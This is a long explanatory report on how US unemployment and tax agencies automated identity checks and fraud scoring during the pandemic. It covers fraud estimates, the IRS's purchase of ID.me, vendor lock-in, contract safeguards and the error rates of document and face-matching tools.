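# Automated decisions in emergencies: what pandemic benefit systems show about speed, safeguards and AI agents

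## Why public benefit agencies automated during the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, public agencies in the United States and other countries used new software to handle benefit claims. Some of it verified applicants' identities, some rated claims for signs of fraud, and some answered questions that staff had no time to answer. Much of this software fits the usual meaning of an automated decision system, which is software that makes or largely determines a decision about a person, such as whether to pay a claim.

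American unemployment insurance (UI), which pays part of lost wages to people out of work, has an unusually full record from the pandemic. More than 53 million people received UI during the crisis, and the programme paid out about $888 billion. Auditors were still publishing findings on those payments in 2026.

### How a claim became a payment

Unemployment insurance (UI) consists of 53 programmes, run by the states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands under local law and broad federal guidelines. In ordinary times, state taxes on employers pay for the benefits and federal money pays for the administration, according to *OIG Oversight of the Unemployment Insurance Program*, an overview by the US Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General (DOL OIG). The department's Employment and Training Administration oversees the states, but a state that misses the federal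 performance targets faces no penalty.

*Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's fiscal advisers, describes how the Employment Development Department (EDD), the state's UI agency, handles a claim. The worker applies, giving personal details, 18 months of work history and the reason the job ended. EDD compares the personal details with records at the Social Security Administration and the state's motor vehicle department. If they match, the claim moves on automatically. If they don't (a middle initial in place of a full middle name is enough), EDD mails the worker a request for documents and waits for them. Partly for this reason, staff process about 40% of applications manually. If the documents arrive late or EDD cannot find them, staff disqualify the claim. This is a procedural denial, a refusal for missing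 a step or deadline, without any finding that the worker was ineligible.

EDD also uses past wages to work out whether the worker earned enough to qualify and how much to pay, normally half of earlier earnings up to $450 a week. Applicants can easily mistake a notice of the amount for a decision. The Massachusetts Department of Unemployment Assistance's *What to expect after you apply for unemployment insurance* warns applicants that the amount in their notice is only an estimate. Former employers can dispute a claim, most often over whether the worker quit or was fired, and EDD then interviews both sides. Once payments begin, Californians must certify every two weeks that they are still able and available to work. Anyone EDD refuses can appeal to an administrative law judge.

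An older flowchart in the files of the Washington State Legislature has much the same sequence, with an identity check near the top that relied on name, earlier address, date of birth and work history. Such a check establishes that the details belong to a real person but not that the applicant is that person, so a thief who has bought the details will pass. In *Reforming Unemployment Insurance to Support American Workers and Businesses*, testimony to Congress, Taylor (2024), senior director of fraud at the identity company ID.me, calls this weaker test validation. The stronger test, which establishes that the applicant is that person, is called verification or identity proofing. Validation worked tolerably well before 2020 because few people stole identities to claim UI. The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks fraudulent claims of every kind probably made up less than 1% of claims in California's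 regular programme.

### Spring 2020

On March 14, 2020, the Labor Department reported 282,000 new unemployment claims. Within two or three weeks, that number had grown tenfold, and by mid-August total claims had passed 57 million. Agencies closed their offices to visitors just as claims began to surge. In the CARES Act of March 2020, Congress added a weekly supplement, extra weeks of payments for people who had used up their benefits, and Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), a temporary federal programme for workers not covered by regular unemployment insurance, such as the self-employed.

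PUA removed most of the checks used for ordinary unemployment claims. A self-employed applicant has no employer to report wages to the state or dispute the claim. For the programme's first nine months, applicants could also certify their own eligibility without documents showing that they had ever worked. This was a deliberate trade-off between speed and security. DOL OIG acknowledges that self-certification helped states pay people sooner, but says it also left the programme highly vulnerable to fraud. Congress first required documents in a law passed in December 2020.

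Old computer systems slowed states down, though perhaps by less than their reputation suggests. Forty-nine states took 50 days on average to start paying the extra weeks of benefit. States with modernised systems started 15 days sooner, and they launched PUA 8 days sooner. These gaps cover only the launch of a programme, and the breakdown came afterwards, in the handling of claims. A strike team that California's governor sent into EDD in July 2020 estimated that each field office held 450 pounds of unopened mail. Fewer than 1% of callers to EDD's call centres reached staff.

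Nationally, only 5 of the 53 agencies paid regular claimants on time in the year from April 2020. At least 6.2 million people waited a month or more.

### The fraud, and why nobody agrees on its size

Agencies faced fraud as well as a backlog of claims. In four states that DOL OIG examined, about a fifth of PUA money in the first six months went to likely fraudsters, and the states paid more than 60% of potentially fraudulent claims. One claim shared its address, a three-bedroom house, with 90 other claims and its email address with 145 others. Together, these claims brought in more than $1.5 million.

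The most cited national estimate of unemployment insurance (UI) fraud comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates fraud of between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of all UI benefits in the period. GAO staff matched a sample of payments against other federal databases and combined the results with an econometric model of claims and economic conditions. The Labor Department objected to the sampling and said the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", as Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) reported. GAO stood by its range, and the department did not dispute that fraud had been rampant at the start.

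The inspector general's figure is $45.6 billion, and it measures something else. Hantz (2022), in *Potentially Fraudulent Unemployment Insurance Payments in High-Risk Areas Increased to $45.6 Billion*, added up payments from March 2020 to April 2022 in four risk categories. Social Security numbers that appeared on claims in more than one state accounted for $29.0 billion, and numbers linked to suspicious email accounts for $16.3 billion. Federal prisoners' numbers added $267 million and dead people's numbers $139 million. (Two later categories, for claimants under 14 and those aged 100 or over, brought the total to $46.9 billion.)

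GAO estimated all fraud from a sample, while the inspector general's staff counted every payment that had one of a few specific warning signs. That count misses a lot of fraud, such as a claim made with one stolen identity, in one state, from an ordinary email address. It can also include payments to honest people, some of whom use email services that hide their identities. The smaller figure is therefore not a proven part of the larger one, though people often treat it that way.

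Later audits give some idea of how much of the flagged money states confirmed as fraud. The inspector general's office sampled 694 claimants across the four flagged categories and hired contractors to review the states' conclusions about them. DOL OIG's *COVID-19* (2025), the first of four audits with that title, found that states had confirmed as fraudulent 25% of the money paid to the sampled multistate claimants. The share was 52% for dead people's Social Security numbers in the second audit (2025), 14% for suspicious email accounts in the third (2025) and 20% for prisoners' Social Security numbers in the fourth (2026). These are not national fraud rates, because the samples were small and the inspector general chose states with high payments per flagged claimant. The contractors also did not judge whether the states had decided correctly. States with weak systems surely missed some fraud,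 but treating every flag as proof would have gone far beyond what the states could confirm.

Other published totals measure different things. By May 2023 states had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments, which is a low minimum because several states reported no fraud at all in some programmes. The inspector general's estimate of at least $191 billion in improper payments also includes honest mistakes, such as a claimant's failure to document a job search. GAO's earlier *Unemployment Insurance* estimated more than $60 billion in fraud by applying the regular programme's fraud rate to the pandemic programmes, a method GAO itself urged caution about. ID.me, which sells identity checks, put fraudulent claims at $400 billion.

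California's estimate of fraud in its regular state unemployment programme depended heavily on how claims were counted. State officials suspected about $20 billion in fraud overall, 94% of it in the temporary federal programmes. They put the regular programme's share at $1.3 billion by counting a claim as fraudulent if the worker had not confirmed their identity when EDD asked. The Legislative Analyst's Office points out that many of these workers had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply, and that others may have given up after trying to send documents to an agency that was not opening its mail. It estimates that the true figure was perhaps as little as $100 million. Counting every failure to respond as fraud makes an identity check appear to have caught many criminals, even if honest people were simply unable to complete it.

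### The case for moving fast

These doubts were little help to the head of a state agency in the summer of 2020. Even on the lower estimates, criminals were taking billions of dollars, and the existing identity match could not stop them because they had the right names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Taylor cites a newspaper interview with a student in Africa who bought stolen identities for $2 each and got a payment from about one attempt in six. Taylor's testimony needs to be treated with care because Taylor's employer sells the remedy, but the findings in the four states by the inspector general, who had no such commercial interest, support it.

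Staff could not check the claims by hand either. EDD was already sending more claims to manual processing than it could handle, and its strike team concluded that the agency's anti-fraud measures delayed payment to everyone without preventing fraud. One of the team's main recommendations was to buy identity verification software in order to cut manual work, a reason that later criticism tends to leave out. A quick automated check also seemed likely to help honest claimants by getting them out of a queue in which a missing middle name could delay payment by weeks.

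An agency that spent a year on careful procurement and field trials would have let both the backlog of claims and the fraud continue. The average benefit in California was about $330 a week, so a worker who waited a month went without about $1,300 at a time when jobs were scarce. By May 2023, states had recovered only $1.2 billion of the $5.3 billion in payments they had identified as fraudulent.

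This is a good argument, but it is stronger for PUA, where fraud was concentrated and ordinary checks were missing, than for regular UI. It supports adding a check to the claims process, but it doesn't establish what should happen to a person who fails the check. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggests that EDD could have extended its deadlines or made provisional payments while documents were waiting to be processed, and neither step would have required slower software.

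Agencies kept using the emergency measures after the pandemic. Evermore and Parker (2026), in *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity*, surveyed the 53 agencies early in 2026 and received valid answers from 34. Most now use identity verification as a core part of the claims process, either for everyone or for claims that look risky, and many flag most suspected fraud before they pay. Respondents described manual review of the flagged claims as a bottleneck, so automation had shifted delays to that stage without eliminating them.

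### Three tools and two kinds of error

The identity check usually comes straight after the application, in place of the old comparison of names and numbers. Applicants may have to photograph a document and then their own face so that software can compare the two. About 45% of states hired contractors that used facial recognition. An agency can also impose the check later, on people it is already paying.

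A fraud score rates how suspicious a claim looks, based on data in the claim such as a shared address or an unusual email domain. Staff or software normally use it between application and first payment to decide which claims to stop, review or send for an identity check. Agencies can also score old claims, as California did in December 2020 before it stopped payments on 1.1 million of them.

A chatbot, a program that answers typed or spoken questions, works alongside the claims process. It may help someone apply, explain a notice or look up the status of a claim. Even if it makes no decisions, a claimant who gets a wrong answer from it about a deadline can lose the benefit.

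Identity checks and fraud scores can both block a legitimate claimant, but the two fields use opposite terms for this mistake. Researchers who study face matching call a result positive when the software concludes that two images show the same person, so wrongly rejecting a claimant is a false negative. In fraud work, a positive is a claim that looks fraudulent, so the same mistake is a false positive. Evermore and Parker, for example, use "false positive" in the fraud sense.

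| What happened | In face matching | In fraud detection | Plain name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool stopped a legitimate claimant | False negative | False positive | Wrongful rejection |
| The tool let an impostor or fraudster through | False positive | False negative | Missed fraud |

A wrongful denial is an agency's decision to refuse or stop benefits for someone entitled to them. A wrongful rejection, which is an error by the tool, becomes a wrongful denial when nobody corrects it in time. How often that happens depends less on the software than on the notices, staff and hearings around it.

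The share of a fraud check's rejections that are wrong depends heavily on how common fraud is. A hypothetical check might stop 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of legitimate ones. If 15% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, it stops 1,350 fraudulent claims and 425 legitimate ones, so about three in four of the claims it stops are fraudulent. If only 1% are fraudulent, it stops 90 fraudulent claims and 495 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in six are fraudulent. An agency that bought such a check for PUA in 2020 and kept it for regular UI could have moved from something like the first case towards the second without changing any settings.

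Agencies can catch that kind of drift only by measuring it, which was one of several things an agency in a hurry could put off. It could begin stopping claims before it had written a notice explaining why or found staff to hear appeals. It could skip testing how often the tool stopped the wrong people, sign a contract that made the supplier hard to replace, and leave the audit for later. The question is whether agencies did deploy these tools before they had adequate notice, appeals, testing, contract terms and audits, and whether they put these safeguards in place once the emergency was over.

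## Buying a system quickly and keeping the option to leave

An agency can hold a supplier only to what the contract requires, so the contract is the first place to look for missing safeguards. The most complete record of a quick pandemic purchase comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, rather than from unemployment insurance. In 2021 the IRS bought identity checks from ID.me to meet a pandemic deadline, and GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025) describes how. At least 25 state agencies bought from the same company, so much of what happened at the IRS is relevant to them too.

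### Stating the need

Anyone buying an identity check first has to decide how certain it must be. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal technical standards, defines three levels. Level 1 requires no evidence. Identity Assurance Level 2 (IAL2), the standard for high confidence, requires documents such as a passport or driver's licence and, if the check is remote, a physical trait such as the applicant's face. Level 3 adds a trained person who supervises the check. In May 2019 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, told federal agencies to follow these guidelines. The IRS judged that most of its online services needed IAL2.

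That ruled out Login.gov, the government's own public sign-in service. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and builds shared services for other agencies, had launched it in 2017, but the IRS concluded in January 2020 that it did not offer IAL2 checks. ID.me did, and Treasury officials told GAO that it was the only company with IAL2 certification when the IRS bought its service in June 2021.

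The requirement was reasonable, because the IRS's old in-house system relied on personal information that thieves can buy, and it also kept many people out. Charles Rettig, then IRS commissioner, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2022 that about 70% of users got through ID.me's check, against about 40% under the old system. But IAL2 specifies only how strong the evidence must be. It doesn't limit how long applicants may wait or set a minimum share of legitimate applicants who must get through, and the IRS could not show GAO any measurable goals of its own. A buyer can add both requirements in one sentence, for example by requiring that 90% of legitimate applicants in every state finish within half an hour.

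### Checking the supplier's claims

In June 2021, ID.me's chief executive gave the company's figure of $400 billion for fraud and said it might be half of all the unemployment money paid. Two House committees, both chaired by Democrats, spent part of 2022 investigating the source of the figure. They published the results that November in the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022).

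ID.me did not give the committees a method for its $400 billion figure. It said it had relied on officials' public statements, estimates by analysts working for the states and its own observations, and it pointed to several published figures. These were all published after the chief executive made the claim, and all were lower. The highest was $357 billion, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which had cited ID.me's figure in reaching its own.

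The committees called the claim nearly ten times too high, but they compared it with the inspector general's narrow count of flagged payments. GAO's later estimate is a fairer comparison, and ID.me's figure is three or four times as high. Fraud was plainly enormous, but an error of this size still matters to a buyer. If half of all claims are fraudulent, about 95% of the claims stopped by the earlier hypothetical check are fraudulent, compared with three in four if the share is 15%. A buyer who believes the higher figure will assume that nearly everyone in a backlog of rejected people is a criminal.

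The other disputed claim concerned waiting times. ID.me told the committees that its automated check could not verify 10% to 15% of users, who then had to prove their identity to an employee on a video call. How long they waited depended largely on how many employees were available. At a meeting in April 2021, while the IRS was considering ID.me for the child tax credit, the company said the wait was "about 2 hours as of today". Its own data for that month show average waits of more than four hours in 14 of the 21 states where it checked unemployment claimants. The average was nearly six hours in Washington and nearly ten in North Dakota.

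The statement may have been literally true, since a figure for one day can differ from a monthly average, but it gave the IRS a poor idea of the service that many claimants were getting. Claimants also could not avoid the queue by booking a time, because ID.me had withdrawn appointments, which it judged were "hindering efficiency". The company has continued to defend its record, and a spokesperson quoted in *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire* (Bracken, 2026) said that it "has consistently outperformed alternatives" in customer service, access and fighting fraud.

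The IRS could have checked what the company told it. According to a list of contracts obtained by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, Arizona's unemployment contract dated from August 2020 and California's from September 2020, so both states had months of experience by April 2021. Making a few phone calls and requesting waiting times by state and month would have taken days at most.

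### Using an agreement that already existed

In March 2021 Congress ordered the IRS to pay part of the child tax credit in advance and to open an online portal for it "as soon as practical". The IRS needed an identity check on the portal and had no time for a new procurement, so it used a blanket purchase agreement that its parent, the Treasury Department, had set up in August 2020. Such an agreement fixes products, prices and terms in advance, and the agency commits money only when it places an order.

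This was a sensible way to meet the deadline, and the portal opened. But the deadline does not explain the choice of supplier, because Treasury had settled on ID.me's product seven months before Congress created the urgent task. The government described the agreement as "a simplified method to procure ID.me software and maintenance", according to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts. It allowed up to $1.155 billion of orders. The seller was V3Gate, a reseller and the only bidder.

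Between June 2021 and April 2025, the IRS committed $234.7 million through this agreement, or about $61 million a year. Treasury as a whole committed $293.9 million. The agreement expired in August 2025, and Treasury signed a new one on December 29, 2025, this time directly with ID.me.

| | Agreement of August 2020 | Agreement of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | V3Gate, for ID.me | ID.me |
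| Length | 5 years | 5 years |
| Ceiling | $1.155 billion | $1.028 billion |
| Committed | $293.9 million | $53.6 million, early in its first year |
| Bids | 1 | 1 |
| Competition, as recorded | Full and open | Full and open |

Press reports of a $1 billion contract refer to the ceiling, and the actual orders are much smaller. According to HigherGov, the IRS's order for 2026 is worth up to $77.1 million, of which the agency committed $30 million at the start. The Social Security Administration added an order for $23.6 million in March 2026. But if the IRS spends the full $77.1 million, it will pay ID.me about a quarter more than its yearly average under the old agreement.

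The last row of the table appears to conflict with Treasury's description of the 2025 award as sole-source. GovContractFinder's *ID.me Sole Source Justification* (2026) has both labels on one page, with a notice justifying limited competition beside a line stating that all businesses are eligible to bid. The contradiction almost certainly comes from federal purchasing rules. Both ID.me agreements sit under contracts on GSA's supply schedule, a standing list of companies with pre-negotiated terms. Because any qualified company can apply to join the schedule, the rules treat orders placed through it as competed. An agency that wants to consider only one company on the schedule must still write what the IRS calls a Limited Sources Justification. The 2025 award can therefore be labelled "full and open" even though Treasury considered only ID.me.

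Treasury said in its notice of January 7, 2026 that it wanted a scalable, secure sign-in and identity service that complied with federal privacy and security rules, and a contractor who would help develop new ways to stop fraud. Any serious competitor would say it could provide that. The description does not explain why only ID.me could meet the need. Login.gov had met IAL2 14 months earlier.

A high number of bids can be just as misleading. Eight companies bid when the Department of Veterans Affairs renewed its ID.me service for $101.6 million, according to OrangeSlices' *VA inks $102M ID.me Identity and Access Management Renewal contract*. But the solicitation, listed on the procurement site FedOps, was for "Brand Name ID.me" and open only to small businesses, so the eight were competing to resell the same product. That competition may have lowered the price, but it excluded rival products.

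### Defining performance

Federal contracts for services generally need a quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets out what the supplier must achieve, how the agency will inspect the work and what level of performance is acceptable. The IRS had no such plan for its identity checks. Officials told GAO that the rules did not require one because the agency was buying software and support through a delivery order, a kind of purchase with lighter monitoring rules. The 2020 agreement carries the industry code for computer manufacturing. But the purchase included call centres and employees who checked people's identities over video, which are services in the ordinary sense of the word.

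A second contract shows that a surveillance plan was feasible. From July 2021, the IRS also bought fraud analysis from ID.me through a different purchasing route, and that contract had a surveillance plan with performance standards and acceptable quality levels. The IRS had committed $8.2 million to it by August 2024. The purchase that controlled taxpayers' access to their own records was nearly thirty times larger and had no such plan.

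The main agreement required a status call every two weeks, reports on how many people passed and failed, and independent certification that the service met NIST's standard. It left the government and the contractor to settle the exact contents of the reports later. The IRS paid only for people whose identity ID.me verified, and V3Gate presented this as an incentive to perform well.

The incentive was real but partial. ID.me had a reason to help people finish, because it earned nothing from an honest person who gave up. But it lost only the fee when that happened, and it earned the same from someone who passed after waiting nine hours as from someone who passed in five minutes. An impostor who got through also counted as a success until somebody noticed.

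A system's pass rate also depends on who is counted. ID.me reports a "true pass rate" that leaves out people who abandon the process and people it considers very likely to be fraudsters. Suppose 1,000 people start a check, of whom 600 pass, 100 fail, 250 give up and 50 look like fraudsters. The pass rate is 86% by ID.me's definition, but 60% of everyone who started. Both figures are accurate, but an agency worried about access also needs to know how many people gave up. It should require the supplier to report this in the contract, before the supplier chooses which figure to publicise.

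Price seems to have been a smaller problem. The Florida Department of Economic Opportunity ordered 500,000 checks at $3.50 each, against a list price of $8.65, so at least one state got a large discount despite being in a hurry. Terms were also open to discussion. The Oregon Employment Department worked from a draft with ID.me's comments before it had a final contract. Agencies that could negotiate price and wording could presumably have negotiated waiting times.

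Treasury may have corrected some of this. HigherGov records the 2025 agreement as performance-based and files it under computer services.

### Why the IRS stayed

In 2022, after an outcry over face matching, the IRS said it would move away from ID.me, but more than four years later it still uses the company. The obvious suspicion is vendor lock-in, where replacing a supplier would cost so much or take so long that the agency keeps it regardless of performance. Four mechanisms could cause lock-in here. California is a useful test because its unemployment agency, EDD, also hired ID.me in 2020 but later replaced it with Socure, another private identity company.

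The shortage of certified suppliers explains the first purchase well. If a system must meet IAL2 and only one company is certified, the buyer has to use that company. But the shortage arose because OMB issued its federal instruction while the market was still young. That instruction did not bind states, and as more suppliers matured, California could choose another one.

The IRS depended on ID.me for longer because the public alternative, Login.gov, was late. In March 2023, GSA's inspector general reported that the agency had misled its customers about Login.gov, which it knew did not comply with NIST's guidelines. That December, the IRS chose ID.me for Direct File, its free tax-filing service, as the only qualified option, according to Biometric Update's *US tax office chooses ID.me over Login.gov for digital ID pilot*. Login.gov reached IAL2 only in October 2024, more than three years after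 the IRS's first order. To keep its promise in 2022, the IRS would have had to lower its security requirement or find another private company. California did the latter, so an agency can leave a vendor without a public alternative, though having one helps.

Existing user accounts can also make a large supplier harder to replace. Collins (2026) reports that ID.me claims 156 million users, any of whom might complain if they had to start again with a new provider. OMB now accepts this as a reason to keep a supplier. *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026) makes Login.gov the default for federal websites but lets agencies offer other providers as well, to spare "a significant population of users" the trouble of switching.

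California seemed to have the same problem, since nearly six million people had given ID.me their biometric data for EDD, but the state left anyway. The difference is probably in how often people use their accounts. Someone claiming unemployment benefits proves their identity near the start of a claim and may never need to do so again. Taxpayers come back every year, and they used the IRS's online services more than 150 million times between June 2021 and November 2024. Existing accounts are therefore likely to make it harder for a tax agency to leave its supplier than for a benefit agency.

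Officials and engineers tend to mention integration work, meaning the work of connecting a supplier's software to the agency's own, as the first obstacle to changing suppliers, but the speed of a recent change at the IRS suggests that it was not the main one there. In January 2025, 29 of the 33 online applications that GAO lists accepted only ID.me. The other four, which needed only level 1, also accepted Login.gov, so the IRS already had a working connection to it. PPC Land's *IRS forces Americans to use ID.me* reported that, as late as June 11, 2026, an IRS web page still told users that they needed an ID.me account. By the end of October the agency was offering Login.gov as well, though it may have been preparing for longer than that, since officials had spoken of plans in 2024.

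State benefit agencies may have found it even easier to change suppliers. The Oregon Employment Department bought a landing page, hosted by ID.me, where claimants proved their identity and received a credential. A state that sends claimants to a supplier's page has less of its own software to rewrite when it changes supplier. California's switch is consistent with this, but it doesn't show how much work the change took.

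Vought signed the Login.gov memo on August 31, 2026. *White House makes Login.gov mandate final with two-year governmentwide rollout* (Kimery, 2026) reports that agencies have one year to add Login.gov to the most heavily used services. The move away from ID.me is still incomplete. The IRS sign-in page directs people to ID.me if they live abroad, have a taxpayer number instead of a Social Security number, or lack a smartphone or tablet with a camera. People who already have a Login.gov account may have to verify themselves again. Treasury moved the other way in October, when it began requiring ID.me for TreasuryDirect, the website where people buy and redeem savings bonds.

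### Lock-in or satisfaction

An agency may also stay with a vendor because its product is good. ID.me let far more people through than the system it replaced, and Rettig, after leaving the IRS, wrote that Login.gov had failed to meet federal standards. Concerns about Login.gov continued after it was certified. In *Identity Verification*, testimony for GAO, Cruz Cain (2026) told Congress that fraudulent accounts had passed Login.gov's IAL2 check by May 2025 and that its anti-fraud team expected more sophisticated attempts. GSA still had no timetable for fixing technical problems that agencies had reported. Even GSA, which runs Login.gov, announced a sole-source agreement with ID.me in July 2026 (GovContractFinder, *Sole Source Justification for ID.me BPA*, 2026).

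The IRS also had more power over its supplier, ID.me, than one would expect of a locked-in customer. After the protests of 2022, it let people verify their identity without a selfie and added privacy conditions to its orders, including deletion of biometric data within 24 to 48 hours. ID.me accepted the conditions, though it complained that they weakened its defences against fraud.

Until October 2024, the IRS stayed with its supplier mainly because no public service met its requirement. The single-bid renewal of December 2025 is harder to defend. By then an alternative existed, with known weaknesses, and the IRS should have compared the two on waiting times, wrongful rejections, fraud and price. But it had set no goals to compare them against, and outsiders could not make the comparison either, because commercial suppliers declined to give GAO detailed prices. It is therefore hard to tell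 whether the IRS renewed because it was satisfied or because it was locked in, since an agency that does not measure performance will renew in either case.

California's experience with another tool shows that dropping a system can cause problems too. EDD stopped using Pondera, a fraud-detection tool, in 2016 because of its cost, then hired the tool's maker again during the pandemic. Dropping it was defensible, because fraud in the regular programme was so rare that most flagged claims were probably honest. But EDD then had to buy the capacity back when it was least able to bargain or test. A small standby contract, with a restart price agreed in advance and a yearly trial on a sample of claims, would have been cheaper insurance than either running the tool in full or abandoning it.

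### Terms that would have helped

Better contract terms would hardly have delayed the IRS's portal. The agency could have placed a first order for six months and made the next one depend on results. A blanket purchase agreement makes this easy because its ceiling doesn't oblige the agency to buy anything. The emergency would still have justified the first order, but officials would have needed a new justification for the second.

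The most useful number to include in that first order would have been a maximum wait for a video call, measured in each state so that a tolerable national average could not hide a ten-hour queue in North Dakota. The contract should also have required the supplier to count people who gave up and to give the agency the underlying records as well as a dashboard. It should have let the agency hold back part of the fee when waits exceeded the maximum, which is better than threatening to end the service because nobody believes that threat in the middle of a crisis.

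A second way to prove identity would have protected applicants and the agency's bargaining position. Applicants in New Jersey waited an average of six minutes for an ID.me video call in April 2021, the shortest wait of any state. New Jersey had also hired another company that checked people in person. The House committees credited the in-person option for the short wait. Other differences between the states may have contributed, but the gap is so large that the option was worth trying elsewhere.

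To leave a supplier, an agency also needs an agreement on what the supplier hands over. The agency should own a record of who passed the check, when and at what level, and the supplier should have to keep working alongside its replacement for some months. Some people will still need a second check. The photographs are the most sensitive part of the file, and the IRS was right to have them deleted. But an agency with the record can move people gradually, at their next sign-in, instead of sending millions through a new check in the same week.

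GSA's own purchasing for Login.gov comes close to this model, but it has also had trouble. In 2024 GSA signed ten-year agreements with eight of 17 bidders, without committing to buy from any of them, according to Biometric Update's *GSA names 8 identity proofing companies for $194.5M in Login.gov contracts*. Yet in April 2025 it gave one of the eight, LexisNexis, a stopgap order on the ground that only one source could do the work, according to OrangeSlices' *In advance of new award GSA Login.gov program to award bridge contract*. A later order worth $163 million went to Xcelerate, with Socure as its subcontractor, according to Biometric Update's *Xcelerate and Socure win $163M Login.gov identity proofing contract*. GSA did bring in a new supplier, but its agreements with eight companies did not ensure that a second supplier was ready when it needed one. To be ready, a backup supplier has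 to handle some real applicants every week, perhaps one in ten, and the agency has to pay for that even in years when it seems unnecessary.

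## Checking identity with documents and face matching

To pass a remote IAL2 check, a person needs at least a phone or computer with a camera, an email address and a valid government photo ID, according to GAO. In its criticism of ID.me, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis pointed out that about 15% of American adults had no smartphone in 2021 and 23% had no desktop or laptop computer. Some claimants therefore drop out before the check begins. The rest go through several automated steps, and different people tend to have trouble with each one.

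### The steps and who fails them

The applicant starts by photographing an identity document, usually a driver's licence. Software reads the text and looks for signs of forgery. An expired licence can fail, and so can a valid one photographed with an old phone. Reviewers also reject genuine documents. *Identity Verification* (2023), a brief from the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, gives two examples. One birth certificate failed because it had "too many folds to be real". Another failed because it was handwritten, although every birth certificate in that state was handwritten when the worker was born.

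In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial products that check identity documents at a laboratory in Maryland, as part of its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Of the seven products, four rejected too many genuine documents to meet the department's minimum standard and five accepted too many fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One product rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of the fakes.

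The next step is the record match, in which software compares the applicant's details with outside records, such as a credit bureau's. Someone with little credit history may have no file to match, and the match can also fail because of a new surname or a shortened first name. The agency may not know why a match failed. In August 2021 a deputy director at the Oregon Employment Department emailed ID.me to ask why a claimant had failed the part of its check that used Equifax, a credit bureau (Cromwell, 2021, *Oregon claimant question*). The email followed up a message from four days earlier and conversations from a couple of weeks before that.

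The applicant then takes a selfie. Face matching works only within limits on pose, lighting, blur, expression and resolution. Grother (2026), a NIST specialist, calls these limits the "capture envelope" in the talk *Face Recognition*. Photographs of dark skin in a dim room or fair skin in harsh light lose detail, which causes failures.

A liveness test checks that a real person is in front of the camera, not a printed photo, mask or recording. The rally's liveness results varied widely between products. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes liveness detection as better than document checking but far worse than face matching.

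Finally, software compares the selfie with the photo on the document. It turns each face into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the two lists are, and accepts the pair if the score is above a threshold chosen by the system's owner. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more honest people. Grother lists very poor images, many years of ageing, childhood and injury as the main remaining causes of missed matches, so an adult whose licence photo is recent and clear should rarely fail this step.

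In the DHS rally's matching test, 1,632 volunteers used three fairly recent phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Five of the 16 products met every DHS goal, and two of those five had reported rejection rates below 1% for genuine pairs. But three products rejected more than half of genuine pairs, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some products had trouble even cropping the face from the licence.

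Anyone who fails can usually try again or have a person check their identity. At ID.me, an employee called a "trusted referee" inspects documents over a video call. Some states instead send people to an office, accept documents by post or fax, or deny the claim and begin a formal review. According to Grother's talk, software is far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired or hurried. Human reviewers are more useful in the other steps, because they can accept a marriage certificate that explains a new surname or ask the applicant to move closer to a window.

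### One-to-one and one-to-many matching

The comparison just described is one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photos show the same person. One-to-many matching compares one photo with every photo in a gallery. An agency might use it to find someone who has claimed under several names.

A one-to-one check harms honest claimants when the software misses a true match, while a one-to-many search harms them when it finds a false match, because they then look like repeat fraudsters. The risk of a false match grows with the number of faces searched. If two strangers match once in a million comparisons, a search through a million strangers will produce one false match on average, at least if the software treats the search as a million separate comparisons.

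False match rates also vary widely between demographic groups. In one example from Grother, the tester set the threshold so that about 1 in 500 searches for people outside the gallery would return a wrong candidate, but the rate was about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. A benefit agency should therefore know which kind of matching it has bought. Of 24 state agencies whose contractors used face matching, 18 had contracts that did not clearly specify the kind, according to the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *ETA and States Need to Ensure the Use of Identity Verification Service* (2023).

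### Differences between demographic groups

Much of the public argument about face matching goes back to tests that NIST published in December 2019. Algorithms failed to match two photos of the same person at rates from below 0.5% to above 10%, and these misses were often more common for women and younger people. Misses were also more common for Asian and American Indian people when the images were good, and for people born in Africa and the Caribbean when the images were poor. NIST's main finding was that false matches differed between groups much more than misses did. In one-to-one matching, false matches were more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

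The larger gap between groups in these results was in false matches, which let an impostor through in a one-to-one check. More false matches make members of the affected group easier to impersonate, which is a serious harm, but do not lead the system to reject them when they apply themselves. This gap therefore does not show that face matching locks minorities out of benefits, though people often cite the results as evidence of that.

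In 2022 NIST traced much of the gap in misses to poor photography, including underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people. Better cameras, better lighting and algorithms that tolerate bad images can reduce that gap. The gap in false matches appears even with excellent photographs, so developers have to fix it in the software. NIST's running page of results, *FRTE Demographics*, says this gap can arise when the training images include too few people from a group.

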